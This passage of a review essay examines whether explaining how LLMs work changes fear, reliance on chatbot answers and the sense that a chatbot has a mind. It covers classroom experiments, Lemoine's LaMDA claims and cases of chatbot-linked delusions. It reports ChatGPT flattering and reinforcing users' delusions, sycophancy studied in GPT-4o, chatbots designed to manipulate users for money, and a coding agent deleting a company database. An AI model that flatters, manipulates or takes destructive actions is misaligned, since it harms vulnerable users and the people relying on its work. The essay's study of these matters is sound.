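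The same survey includes a rough measure of how capable people think AI is. Participants said whether they thought AI would be at least as good as human doctors at managing medical treatment in 10 to 20 years. Of those with an opinion, about 40 percent in each LLM group thought so before reading. Afterward, the figures were 39 percent for the human-like wording and 35 percent for the plain wording, and both changes could easily be due to chance. The texts' explanation of word statistics might have lowered expectations, while OpenAI's report of results comparable to those of PhD students might have raised them. Forecasting whether AI will match doctors is also very different from estimating what a chatbot can do today.

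### Children who build AI

Videos and articles teach only a limited amount about how something works, so researchers who study children have often let them build or train an AI system instead. In *Growing up with AI*, Druga (2018) notes that young people in earlier studies found smart agents friendly and trustworthy and sometimes deferred to them when making decisions. For the thesis, 107 children aged 7 to 14 from four countries programmed and taught such agents.

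*A is for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the MIT Media Lab, reports on preschool children who trained and played with social robots. The activities taught them about systems that follow stored rules, systems that learn from labeled examples, and systems that generate something new. The children's median score on questions about these ideas was 70 percent.

If Weizenbaum's maxim applied to the children, they should have come to see the robots as less intelligent. The older children did come to see them as less smart than themselves, but the younger ones came to see them as smarter. Yet the younger children saw the robots as toys, while the older ones saw them more as people. An older child could therefore leave the lessons less impressed by the robot's intelligence but more inclined to treat it as a person, a combination the usual claim about explanation doesn't allow for.

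When a child is asked whether a robot is smarter than she is, her answer depends partly on how smart she thinks she is. A five-year-old who has just struggled to train a robot may be judging her own ability. The same problem applies to the LLM users who compared themselves with chatbots in the Elon University survey.

In other projects, Van Brummelen, Tabunshchyk and Heng (2021), in *Alexa, Can I Program You?*, asked students about Alexa before and after they programmed it, and Druga and Ko (2021), in *How do children's perceptions of machine intelligence change*, studied children who trained and coded programs. Before-and-after comparisons need a control group. Children who spend a day with encouraging adults and a working gadget may change their minds about it for reasons unrelated to understanding, and only a similar group doing something else would show how much of the change those reasons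 explain.

These lessons may also reveal more than any lesson on LLMs could. A child who writes a voice assistant's replies, like the author of an ELIZA script, can see exactly why it answered as it did. Someone who trains a small program on 20 pictures of cats can guess which pictures caused its mistakes. Nobody can trace an LLM's answer back to its training this way, so even if building simple AI systems did make children less impressed, adults who study LLMs might react differently.

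### The missing experiments on fear

None of these experiments directly measured fear of AI after a technical explanation. Chen and colleagues asked about general feelings, and Hou and colleagues asked whether people might lose control of AI, which someone can believe without being afraid. It is hard to find randomized experiments that explain how an LLM works and then either measure fear or compare people's estimates of a model's capabilities with its real performance.

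Some studies come close to testing whether explaining the mechanism reduces fear. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues measured fear of a chatbot in an experiment with 220 people in April 2023, when many had never used one. But they compared people who had a short conversation with the chatbot to people who had none, which tests exposure rather than explanation. *Empowering Adults with AI Literacy* (Cao, Lee and Peng, 2025) used short educational videos. Its subtitle presents fear as something to "harness" for critical thinking, so at least some educators don't aim to remove it.

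A good experiment on fear would also have to be large. In Tully and colleagues' Study 5, the correlation between AI knowledge and fear was −0.11. If we generously assume that knowledge caused all of it, and that a lesson could raise someone's score on their 17-question test by about five correct answers, the difference between a weak score and a strong one, fear would fall by about a quarter of a standard deviation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that, researchers would need roughly 275 people in each group, more than twice as many as Chen and colleagues had in their first study. If the lesson taught only half as much, which is optimistic for five minutes of video, they would need about 1,100 per group.

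## Experiments that teach the mechanism and measure reliance on answers

Several teams have tested whether lessons about LLMs change how people use a chatbot's answers. People's opinions of a chatbot are a poor guide to how much they rely on it. A student may say that ChatGPT understands nothing and still copy its solution to a math puzzle because copying is easier than checking.

In the 604-person follow-up by Chen and colleagues, the companion video raised people's ratings of LLMs' mental capacities but hardly changed how often they relied on an LLM's answers. When answering factual questions with the fictitious LLM's help, people who had seen the video gave its answer 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.8 percent for people who had seen no video.

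### A short text and eight puzzles

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a lesson much like the ones that critics of AI hype recommend. In October 2024 they randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school to read one of two texts. The control text gave only a general description of ChatGPT and its strengths. The longer text, which took about three and a half more minutes to read, began with the same description. It then explained that ChatGPT predicts the next word, with the example "The dog is ___", and that it doesn't think or experience the world as people do. It also gave advice on writing prompts and described ChatGPT's typical failures, such as made-up facts, mistakes in logic and a confident tone when it is wrong, with screenshots of real errors.

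The students then worked through eight competition puzzles written for seventh and eighth graders. Each came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for four. For each puzzle, students either used ChatGPT's solution or chose their own answer from four options.

| | Control text | Text on mechanism and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice (over-reliance) | 38 of 68 times (55.9%) | 37 of 76 times (48.7%) |
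| Rejected right advice (under-reliance) | 13 of 68 times (19.1%) | 28 of 76 times (36.8%) |
| Good decisions, with half the advice right | 62.5% | 57.2% |
| Good decisions, if nine in ten pieces of advice were right | 77% | 62% |

The last two rows follow from the first two. A good decision means accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, so if a share q of the advice is right,

good decisions = q × (share of right advice accepted) + (1 − q) × (share of wrong advice rejected)

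In the experiment, half of ChatGPT's advice was right (q = 0.5). The control group accepted 80.9 percent of the right advice and rejected 44.1 percent of the wrong advice, so it decided correctly 0.5 × 80.9 + 0.5 × 44.1 = 62.5 percent of the time. The students who read the full text decided correctly 0.5 × 63.2 + 0.5 × 51.3 = 57.2 percent of the time. If ChatGPT had been right 90 percent of the time and the students had behaved the same way, the figures would have been 0.9 × 80.9 + 0.1 × 44.1 = 77 percent for the control group and 0.9 × 63.2 + 0.1 × 51.3 = 62 percent for those who read the full text. At these rates of acceptance and rejection, the lesson would improve decisions only if ChatGPT were wrong more than about 70 percent of the time.

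The second calculation is probably closer to what students face now. AI systems that settle open problems in mathematics are unlikely to fail half of a set of puzzles for 13-year-olds, even if researchers chose the puzzles for their difficulty. As chatbots improve, a lesson that simply makes people reject more of what chatbots tell them will lead them to reject more correct answers.

However, 36 students is a very small sample. The fall in over-reliance was not statistically significant, and the published figures are compatible with anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. The rise in under-reliance was significant, but the true effect could plausibly be as small as 2 points or as large as 33. Puppart and Aru would have needed about 250 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance of the size they observed. Their experiment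 gives us reason to doubt that a short text reliably helps and to worry that it might do harm, but it doesn't establish the size of either effect.

A good explanation remains that the text made students suspicious of ChatGPT in general. Puppart and Aru thought this fitted the data badly because general suspicion should have reduced over-reliance too. But over-reliance did fall by 7 points, and the study was too small to rule out a much larger fall. Students who had read about the mechanism and its limits accepted right advice 14 points more often than wrong advice, compared with 25 points in the control group, so they were, if anything, worse at telling which solutions to doubt.

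Suspicion alone would not have helped the students much, because they struggled to solve the puzzles themselves. Nineteen of the 36 accepted a solution in which ChatGPT had calculated that an object weighed −200 grams. Across both groups, students rejected wrong advice 69 times and then found the right answer 22 times, or 32 percent, when guessing among the four options would have given them 25 percent. Overall, they got 43 percent of the puzzles right, but would have got 50 percent by accepting all of ChatGPT's advice. The design exaggerates this gap, because the researchers removed ChatGPT's answer from the four options, so students who rejected right advice had no right answer to choose.

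### Answers that contradict themselves

Chen and colleagues came closer to testing an explanation of the mechanism alone, and they had far more participants. They separately varied whether the fictitious LLM's answer was right and whether its explanation contradicted the answer. For example, some participants read that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, followed by a statement that diving there is completely banned.

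The machine video, which explains next-word prediction, barely changed overall agreement with the LLM, which was 75.1 percent, but it did change which answers people accepted. Its viewers agreed with self-contradictory answers 57 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent across all four groups, and with consistent answers 87 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent. The overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012). Unlike the Estonian students, these viewers didn't become more suspicious of everything.

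It is less clear that this helped them. By design, half of the contradictory answers were right and half of the consistent ones were wrong, so noticing a contradiction didn't help participants choose the right answer. The researchers also picked questions that most people couldn't answer from memory. Across all groups, people agreed with the LLM 80 percent of the time when it was wrong and 71 percent of the time when it was right, a difference that could be due to chance.

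In ordinary use, a contradiction is more likely to be a sign of error, so someone who has learned to notice contradictions would catch some mistakes. But she would miss others, such as a made-up court case in a well-written brief, which usually contradicts nothing else in the brief. The machine video did not make people doubt answers of that kind.

### A workshop with practice

The most encouraging classroom result comes from a longer lesson, a two-hour workshop studied in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026). The study included 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school, 76 of whom attended the workshop. They learned how LLMs generate text and why they make mistakes, discussed common problems in chatbot answers, and then practiced in small groups. Each group started with a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work,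 tried it, judged the answer, and, if it fell short, revised the prompt or asked a follow-up question.

Two days later, these pupils and 40 others who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The researchers had left important information out of half the prompts, without telling the pupils, so that the chatbot would tend to give a vague or incomplete answer.

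| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested prompt when it was incomplete | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Used the suggested prompt when it was complete | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for final answers (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, in that their judgments depended more on whether the prompt was complete.

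One result resembles what happened with the puzzles. When pupils without the training replaced a complete suggested prompt with their own, their answers scored about 4 points lower, out of 20, than when they used the suggestion. Workshop pupils' scores showed no such drop. Follow-up questions were also associated with better answers only among pupils who had attended. Rejecting a chatbot's first suggestion helps only if the user has something better to replace it with, and the workshop seems to have given pupils some idea of what that might be.

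The main weakness is that Clerc and colleagues couldn't assign pupils at random. They assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so a stronger science teacher or more talkative pupils in one class could have produced some of the difference. They also didn't measure science ability beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if these were mostly weaker or less motivated pupils, their absence would have made the workshop group's results look better. Differences like these could easily explain a one-point gap in the final score. They are less likely to explain a doubled rate of follow-up questions, a habit the pupils had practiced.

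The test came only two days later, so it doesn't show how long the habit lasts. Pupils also had the chatbot's help throughout, so their scores don't measure how much science they learned.

Before the problem-solving session, the pupils completed a questionnaire on AI, which included questions about how reliable they found ChatGPT's answers and whether they knew its limits. The correlation between their questionnaire scores and their scores on the problems was 0.01, so asking the pupils about themselves would have revealed little about how they did on the problems.

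### Playing the part of an LLM

People rely on chatbots for facts, and may also take their advice on what to buy or whom to give money to. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a 15-minute game in which the player acts as an LLM in training. Players first predict tokens, as in pretraining, then imitate model answers, and finally choose between two acceptable responses according to what human raters would prefer. A displayed penalty rises when they choose badly. The game teaches the mechanism more completely than either the Estonian text or the machine video because it includes post-training.

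The researchers randomly assigned 274 US adults to play the game or to watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, one tried to get money by any means without giving a cause, and one steered users toward particular hotels. Participants knew the money was imaginary.

Players of the game had 42 percent lower odds of complying with the chatbot. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that 42 percent fewer people complied. In the control group, 32.4 percent paid the chatbot that had no cause. A 42 percent reduction in the odds would lower that share to about 22 percent. The evidence is only moderately strong (p = 0.045), and the true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 65 percent.

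The success rate fell for all three chatbots, including the one collecting for charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may build a general resistance to all persuasion. There are some signs that players could tell manipulation from legitimate persuasion. Among people who paid, those who had played the game gave more to the charity and less to the scam than the control group, but these subgroups are small and people selected themselves into them by paying.

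The resistance may also have come from something other than learning how LLMs work. The game includes examples of manipulation, has players produce persuasive messages about losing weight, and demonstrates how LLMs use emotional appeals. Players who have just produced such messages may recognize the technique when a chatbot uses it on them, whether or not they remember how LLMs work. Players rated their own AI literacy higher than the control group did, but neither these ratings nor trust in AI predicted who gave in to the chatbot.

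### Earlier evidence from airplane spotting

Before chatbots became common, researchers studied reliance on other kinds of AI system. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is the largest study of how this reliance varies with knowledge, with 9,000 adults surveyed in nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of military airplanes and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

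Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to trust it about the right amount. The results roughly fit that pattern. After advice from the AI system, people with the least background in AI changed their answers an estimated 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most.

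If the curve reflects cause and effect, a short lesson could make a complete beginner rely on AI more. But the "background" index only partly measured what people knew. Two knowledge questions, so difficult that only 25 people answered both correctly, made up one fifth of it. The rest covered things like having heard about AI from friends and having used AI applications. The curve also counts every changed answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so someone who changes her answer 16 percent of the time may just be more stubborn than someone who does so 20 percent of the time, without making better decisions.

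A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), did measure responses to right and wrong advice separately. The researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where all students learn about AI and its military uses, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the trials analyzed, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. But they failed to take right advice about as often as the public did (44.4 and 45.1 percent), although some who didn't take it may simply have been confident in their first answer.

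The cadets made fewer errors of one kind than the public and no more of the other, but knowledge of AI may not be the reason. They scored much higher on the index of AI background. After Kahn and colleagues adjusted for which group people belonged to, however, the index didn't predict who followed wrong advice. Military training in making decisions under pressure could explain the difference just as well as lessons on AI. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, when people had far more experience with AI.

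### Explanation, warning or practice

Nearly all of these lessons combined an explanation of the mechanism with something else, so it is hard to tell which part worked. The machine video comes closest to explanation alone, and it made people a little more selective without changing how much they relied on the LLM overall.

Warnings worked better in the older experiments that Puppart and Aru summarize. In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin gave people a short warning that an AI model performs worse on data unlike its training data. People who read it relied less on the model's wrong advice. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. The Estonian experiment did not reproduce this result. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust real LLMs differently from the simulated AI systems in earlier studies.

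The content of the warnings may matter as well. Chiang and Yin warned that the model tends to fail on unfamiliar cases, so readers could tell when to trust it and when to doubt it. The Estonian students read that ChatGPT's errors are unpredictable, and that it may explain quantum physics correctly and then fail at a simple logic puzzle. This was a fair description of chatbots in 2024, but it gave students a reason to doubt every solution without helping them decide which of the eight to doubt most. The text's practical tips, such as asking the same question several times, were of little use with a screenshot.

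A specific warning isn't always enough, either. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, trained people to guard against LLMs' tendency to agree with whatever the user already thinks. Sixty adults ranked items in imagined survival situations, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o, and then gave a final ranking. People who began with worse rankings got worse advice, because the model tended to repeat their mistakes. Everyone watched a video about this tendency. Some then learned general tips for writing prompts, while others learned ways to avoid leading the model, such as keeping their own assumptions out of the prompt.

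After the more specific training, the model was much less likely to put a user's wrong items where the user had put them. But it repeated as many of the wrong items as before, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. Koyuturk and colleagues had 60 participants, so they could have missed a modest improvement, and they had no group without training.

Knowing the mechanism might help someone anticipate this failure. Koyuturk and colleagues point out that the model needn't be trying to please anyone. A user's words become part of the context, which makes the model more likely to use them again. Someone who understands this has a good reason to ask for a ranking before showing the model her own. But a lesson that stops at "it predicts the next word" leaves her to work out how the explanation applies to what she types.

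Practice is the most promising ingredient, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the French workshop, which also lasted about 30 times as long as the Estonian students spent reading. *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (Ognibene, Theophilou and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier pilot that also used practice. Thirty high school students tried to get ChatGPT to hold an educational conversation, struggled, learned some prompting strategies and tried again. Afterward, they felt more positive about AI and understood its limits better. The researchers' summary mentions no comparison group and no test of whether students would accept a wrong answer, so the pilot shows at most that such a lesson can improve attitudes.

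To separate the three ingredients, researchers would have to randomly assign people to equally long lessons that either explain the mechanism, warn of specific errors or give practice in checking, and then record how they treat right and wrong answers. They would also have to choose tasks that people can check. Few of the Estonian students who rejected a wrong solution could solve the puzzle themselves, and Chen and colleagues' participants had little chance of knowing the answers to their questions. A student who can't tell whether a chatbot's algebra is right may benefit most from an algebra lesson, but none of these experiments compared that with a lesson on AI.

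## People who know the mechanism and still perceive a mind

The lessons in these experiments lasted between a few minutes and two hours, so perhaps people didn't learn enough from them. Other people have known far more about a program and still seemed to treat it as if it had a mind, although the most famous example is one of the weakest.

### Weizenbaum's secretary

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and "surely knew it to be merely a computer program", yet after typing a few lines to it she asked him to leave the room. Reactions like hers convinced him that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The story is evidence against his own 1966 claim that a program's magic crumbles once someone explains it.

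Weizenbaum's versions of the story about the secretary differ a little. Berry and Ciston (2024), who investigated it for the Eliza Archaeology project, quote a 1967 paper in which she asks to try the program. In a recording on the podcast 99% Invisible, Weizenbaum says he sat her down at the keyboard himself and looked over her shoulder. Berry and Ciston's team wondered whether she was a composite of several users, but by August 2024 they were fairly sure they knew her name.

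If Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary did ask him to leave while she used ELIZA, that doesn't show that she saw a mind in it. Her boss was reading what she typed, and people want privacy for their diaries too, without thinking that a diary understands them. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, suggests on 99% Invisible that people open up to a machine because they think it won't judge them. If so, knowing that ELIZA was a program may have made the secretary more willing to confide in it. She may also have known that it was a program without knowing about its keywords and templates.

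The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby understood such programs well enough to write some later. He had worked in a state hospital where patients saw a therapist about once a month, and he thought a program could help. Weizenbaum called the idea wicked. Both men knew that no one was listening to the patient, but they disagreed about whether a patient needs someone to listen.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

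Blake Lemoine's case is clearer, because he said outright that LaMDA was sentient. In 2022 he was an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organization. He had studied cognitive and computer science, worked at Google for seven years, and helped develop an algorithm for removing bias from machine learning systems (Tiku, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, 2022). He began talking to LaMDA to check whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language.

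Lemoine told NPR (2022) that when he asked LaMDA about religion, it said it had a soul. He was also impressed when, in a discussion of whether robots are slaves, LaMDA asked how a butler differs from a slave. Lemoine answered that a butler gets paid, and LaMDA replied that it didn't need money because it was an AI, which he took as awareness of its own needs. He told Tiku that he decides who is a person by talking to them, whether they have "a brain made of meat in their head" or a billion lines of code. By his own account, he concluded that LaMDA was a person as a priest (he was an ordained Christian mystic) before trying to prove it with experiments.

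Google's ethicists and technologists reviewed Lemoine's claims and rejected them. A spokesman said there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and "lots of evidence against it". He said such systems imitate the exchanges found in millions of sentences and can riff on any fantastical topic. Google put Lemoine on paid leave for violating its confidentiality policy after he invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and talked to a representative of a congressional committee.

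One episode makes it hard to attribute Lemoine's belief to ignorance. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it replied that it was a dialogue agent. Lemoine said that Tiku had never treated it like a person, "So it thought you wanted it to be a robot." He had correctly noticed that the model's answers depend on what the user writes. But he used this only to dismiss the answer he disliked, though it counts just as much against his own transcripts, in which he wrote to LaMDA as if to a person.

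### A mistake about facts or about philosophy

Lemoine's critics identified different mistakes. Emily Bender told Tiku that people haven't learned to stop imagining a mind behind text that machines produce mindlessly, and she blamed terms such as "learning" and "neural nets" for suggesting a false likeness to the brain. Miles Brundage of OpenAI told Fortune (2022) that the affair showed how easily some people conflate creativity, intelligence and consciousness. Someone who understood transformers perfectly could still confuse these concepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had tweeted a few months earlier that large language models "may be slightly conscious".

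*The Jovian Duck*, a commentator's blog post, summarizes Lemoine's technical defense that LaMDA contained a language model but also many other components. He relied more on philosophy, however. The Independent's *Google engineer who claims its AI had become 'sentient'* reports him saying that his belief was religious and that nobody could scientifically prove or disprove the sentience of anything. A commentator for the think tank Theos (2022) found LaMDA's conversation obviously imitative but still thought Lemoine had raised a genuine question. The Prindle Institute (2022) notes that researchers disagree about whether sentience could emerge in a system that tracks statistical relations between words.

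The philosophers Curtis and Savulescu discuss an exchange in which the Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas asked LaMDA how he could be sure it wasn't a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves like a person but experiences nothing. LaMDA replied that he would have to take its word for it, and that he couldn't prove he wasn't one either. This reply is a fair summary of the philosophical problem and also what a model trained on discussions of zombies would likely write.

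A lesson on attention and token probabilities can't settle whether a system like LaMDA could be sentient, because that is partly a philosophical question. But Lemoine also made an error he had the information to avoid when he treated LaMDA's statements about itself as strong evidence of sentience. Its training would have produced those statements whether or not it was sentient.

Agüera y Arcas was one of the two executives who looked into Lemoine's claims and dismissed them. That same week, he wrote in The Economist that in talking to LaMDA he had "felt the ground shift under my feet" and increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent. This didn't contradict his dismissal, since intelligence isn't sentience. He had a strong impression, as Lemoine did, but he didn't conclude from it that LaMDA was sentient.

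### False beliefs from long conversations

In 2025 and 2026, doctors and journalists described people who developed false beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. Some of these people knew very little about the technology. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had asked ChatGPT everyday questions for a couple of years before he asked it about pi in May 2025. According to Fortune (2025), over about three weeks and 300 hours of conversation he came to believe he had discovered a formula with limitless potential. He also thought his mathematics could break encryption and had made the chatbot sentient. Toronto Life reports that he didn't know about an April update that let ChatGPT remember details from earlier chats.

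Brooks was skeptical at first and kept asking ChatGPT whether he was crazy. Understanding the mechanism might have helped him here. A model generates its answer from the text in its context, which by then included a long story in which Brooks was a genius, so asking in the same conversation could not give him an independent second opinion.

James, who asked reporters to use only his middle name, works in technology. He spent nearly $1,000 on a computer to free what he took to be a sentient ChatGPT from OpenAI. Gold reports in *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* that James had already considered that an AI might be sentient when ChatGPT brought up their earlier chats without his supplying them. He didn't know that OpenAI had expanded ChatGPT's memory, and he took the recall as a reason to rescue it. Knowing about the expanded memory would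 have removed that piece of evidence, but perhaps not his belief that ChatGPT was sentient.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old American medical professional whose more thorough knowledge didn't protect her. She reported a firm understanding of how LLMs work and extensive experience with them, though not with chatbots. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using ChatGPT, partly to find out whether her dead brother, a software engineer, had left an AI version of himself for her to find. The chatbot warned her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and reassured her that she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with her brother.

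Her case is the best evidence in the medical literature that understanding LLMs isn't always enough, but it is a single case with many other possible causes. She had a mood disorder, took prescription stimulants and described a lifelong tendency to magical thinking. Nobody tested her understanding of LLMs, and it is unclear which part of it should have stopped her. An engineer could have trained a model on his own messages before he died, so her original hope was far-fetched but didn't contradict anything about how LLMs work.

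Pierre and colleagues nevertheless include better AI literacy among the measures that might prevent such cases. Jutla (2026), in *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility*, objects that a conversational interface persuades even people who know better, and cites Ms. A as an example. Jutla compares the emphasis on educating users to the way the gambling industry drew attention to problem gamblers and away from its own practices. Jutla's argument is a good reason to regulate products as well as teach people, but it doesn't show that teaching is useless.

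Anthony Tan, an app developer in Toronto, had written a master's thesis on how people become attached to AI companions. After months of intense conversation with ChatGPT, he came to believe that he was living in a simulation and spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. Telus (2025) reports that he had existing mental health conditions. In *Surviving AI Psychosis*, Tan writes that he should have been better informed than the average person about the psychological dangers of chatbots, but wasn't. Ms. A's case is evidence against a reader's comment on his essay in Reboot, which said that once people know what an LLM is, it becomes "pretty much impossible to go insane over it".

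Some of these delusions weren't about the chatbot. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a student in his twenties who became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. A person could hold them while regarding the chatbot as a next-token predictor that happened to be right. According to PsyPost, Østergaard suggested in 2023 that knowing something is a machine while it seems alive might help trigger psychosis in vulnerable people, though this idea is still speculative.

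### What ended the delusions

Being taught how LLMs work doesn't seem to have ended any of these episodes. Brooks began to doubt when the officials he had warned didn't reply, and he gave up the belief after reading a response from Google's Gemini that the claims couldn't be true. James read a newspaper article about Brooks and recognized himself in it. Ms. A recovered with antipsychotic medication but relapsed three months later, after her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the medication and restarted the stimulants and she had again slept too little. Her earlier experience of what a chatbot could do to her didn't prevent the relapse.

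Learning how LLMs work may still help people make sense of what happened to them. Brooks and James now moderate the Human Line, a support group of about 200 people. Early on, members spent much of their time reading chat transcripts and studying LLMs, according to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). The group now focuses on peer support. James says other members disagree with him and make him wait, which ChatGPT never did.

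### An explanation that worked

In Commoncog's *A Vaccine for Anthropomorphism of AI*, a business writer describes how his father, who is good with engines but not with computers, treated chatbots as an authority and took their political opinions seriously. The writer had found that saying "it's just autocomplete" doesn't persuade people, because they compare ChatGPT with their phone's keyboard and see that ChatGPT does much more. When he said it was just pattern matching, they answered that humans do that too.

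He asked his father to picture words as stars and the relationships between them as arrows. People hired to train the model write lists of the best places to visit in London or Tokyo, and the model learns the pattern. When asked about Bali, it moves the same arrows to another part of the sky. Afterwards, his father changed how he saw and used LLMs. When a chatbot makes a silly mistake, they can now say that it moved the arrows badly instead of asking why it is so stupid.

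The evidence is one man's account of his father and a few friends. His explanation included the conclusion that the model isn't a person, so his father may have accepted that conclusion because he trusted his son. The man himself calls the explanation "useful but not accurate". It fits AI's recent proofs of open problems especially badly. Someone who believed it completely would defer less to chatbots but also underestimate them.

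### Polite to a computer

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney tested whether ordinary users who know that a computer has no feelings are still polite to it. Participants took a short lesson from a computer, which then praised its own teaching. They next rated its performance on the same computer, on a different one or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave it better ratings, just as people rate a teacher more kindly when the teacher is the one asking.

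Nass and Moon reported that their participants were experienced computer users who afterward denied that they would ever be polite to a computer. The researchers concluded that people apply social habits without thinking when a machine gives the right cues, such as words and turn-taking, and that this behavior does not come from believing the machine has a mind.

The effect may not last. When Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment for a 2023 paper, people were no longer politer to the desktop computer they had used. Heyselaar suggests that people respond this way mainly to new technology. A chatbot gives much stronger social cues than a 1990s desktop computer, so the response might take longer to wear off, if it does.

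### Detecting agents too readily

One theory holds that people evolved to detect agents, meaning beings that act on purpose, even on thin evidence. Freire and colleagues trace it to Stewart Guthrie and Justin Barrett, who were explaining religious belief. Suppose the grass rustles, running away costs 1 unit of effort, and failing to run from a lion costs 1,000. Running is worthwhile whenever

probability of a lion × 1,000 > 1

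that is, whenever the probability is above 0.1 percent. An animal that follows this rule may be wrong nearly every time it runs and still do better than one that waits for proof.

Conversation seems to be an especially strong cue that something has a mind. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which infants about a year old watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which beeped back in turn. When the box then rotated, the infants looked in the direction it faced, as they do with people but not with ordinary objects. Fluent English may well lead adults to perceive a mind in an LLM, if beeping in turn is enough to make infants respond this way.

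However, expectations affect how readily people detect agents. In another study that Reinecke and colleagues describe, participants looked for other beings in a virtual forest that had none. The researchers told some participants that the chance of meeting one was 5 percent and told others that it was 95 percent. People reported more beings in mist than in clear conditions, but their expectations had a larger effect. Accurate information about a machine could therefore weaken the impression that it has a mind, as well as correct the belief that it does.

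### How far the comparison with visual illusions holds

Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind in fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, and they warn that knowing one is talking to a computer may not prevent it. Similarly, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines have arrowheads that point outward on one and inward on the other, and one line looks longer even to people who have measured both.

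A person's reflective belief, which is what she would say after thinking about it, can differ from her immediate response. A programmer friend of Commoncog's writer described a coding agent as having "malicious" capabilities after one deleted a company's database. When pressed, he said he didn't believe that LLMs could have malicious intent. The writer took about 11 months to stop typing "please" and "thank you" to LLMs. Chen and colleagues' machine video didn't clearly lower people's ratings of LLMs' mental capacities, but those ratings measured reflective beliefs, so they provide little evidence about immediate responses like these.

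But the impression of a mind varies far more between people than the Müller-Lyer illusion does. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, read a shortened version of Lemoine's document and saw a computer program, not a person. Practice also seems to weaken the impression, judging by the writer's 11 months, and in the virtual forest people's expectations changed what they perceived. Anyone can check the lines with a ruler, but there is no agreed test for consciousness. Unlike a drawing, a chatbot can also argue for a mistaken belief. Each time Brooks went back to check, ChatGPT told him that he was right.

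The illusion is therefore a fairly good model of the programmer's slip but a poor model of the delusions, because Brooks and James came to believe their impressions on reflection instead of recognizing them as false. As an idea for future research, Reinecke and colleagues suggest teaching students about their own tendency to see minds, along with how LLMs work, and then showing them a convincing answer that contains made-up information.

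### Why cases can't show how often this happens

Cases like Lemoine's and Ms. A's show that people can know how a language model works and still perceive a mind in it, but they don't show how often that happens. Journalists are more likely to write about an engineer who thinks his chatbot is alive than about his colleagues who don't. When Lemoine told a Google machine learning mailing list of about 200 people that LaMDA was sentient, no one responded.

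The figures here for psychosis don't separate people by how much they know about language models. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 people by NPR's calculation. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* found that only 0.013 percent of patients with a psychosis diagnosis at one American medical center had records describing AI conversations that worsened their psychosis. Doctors may often not have asked about chatbots or written down the answer.

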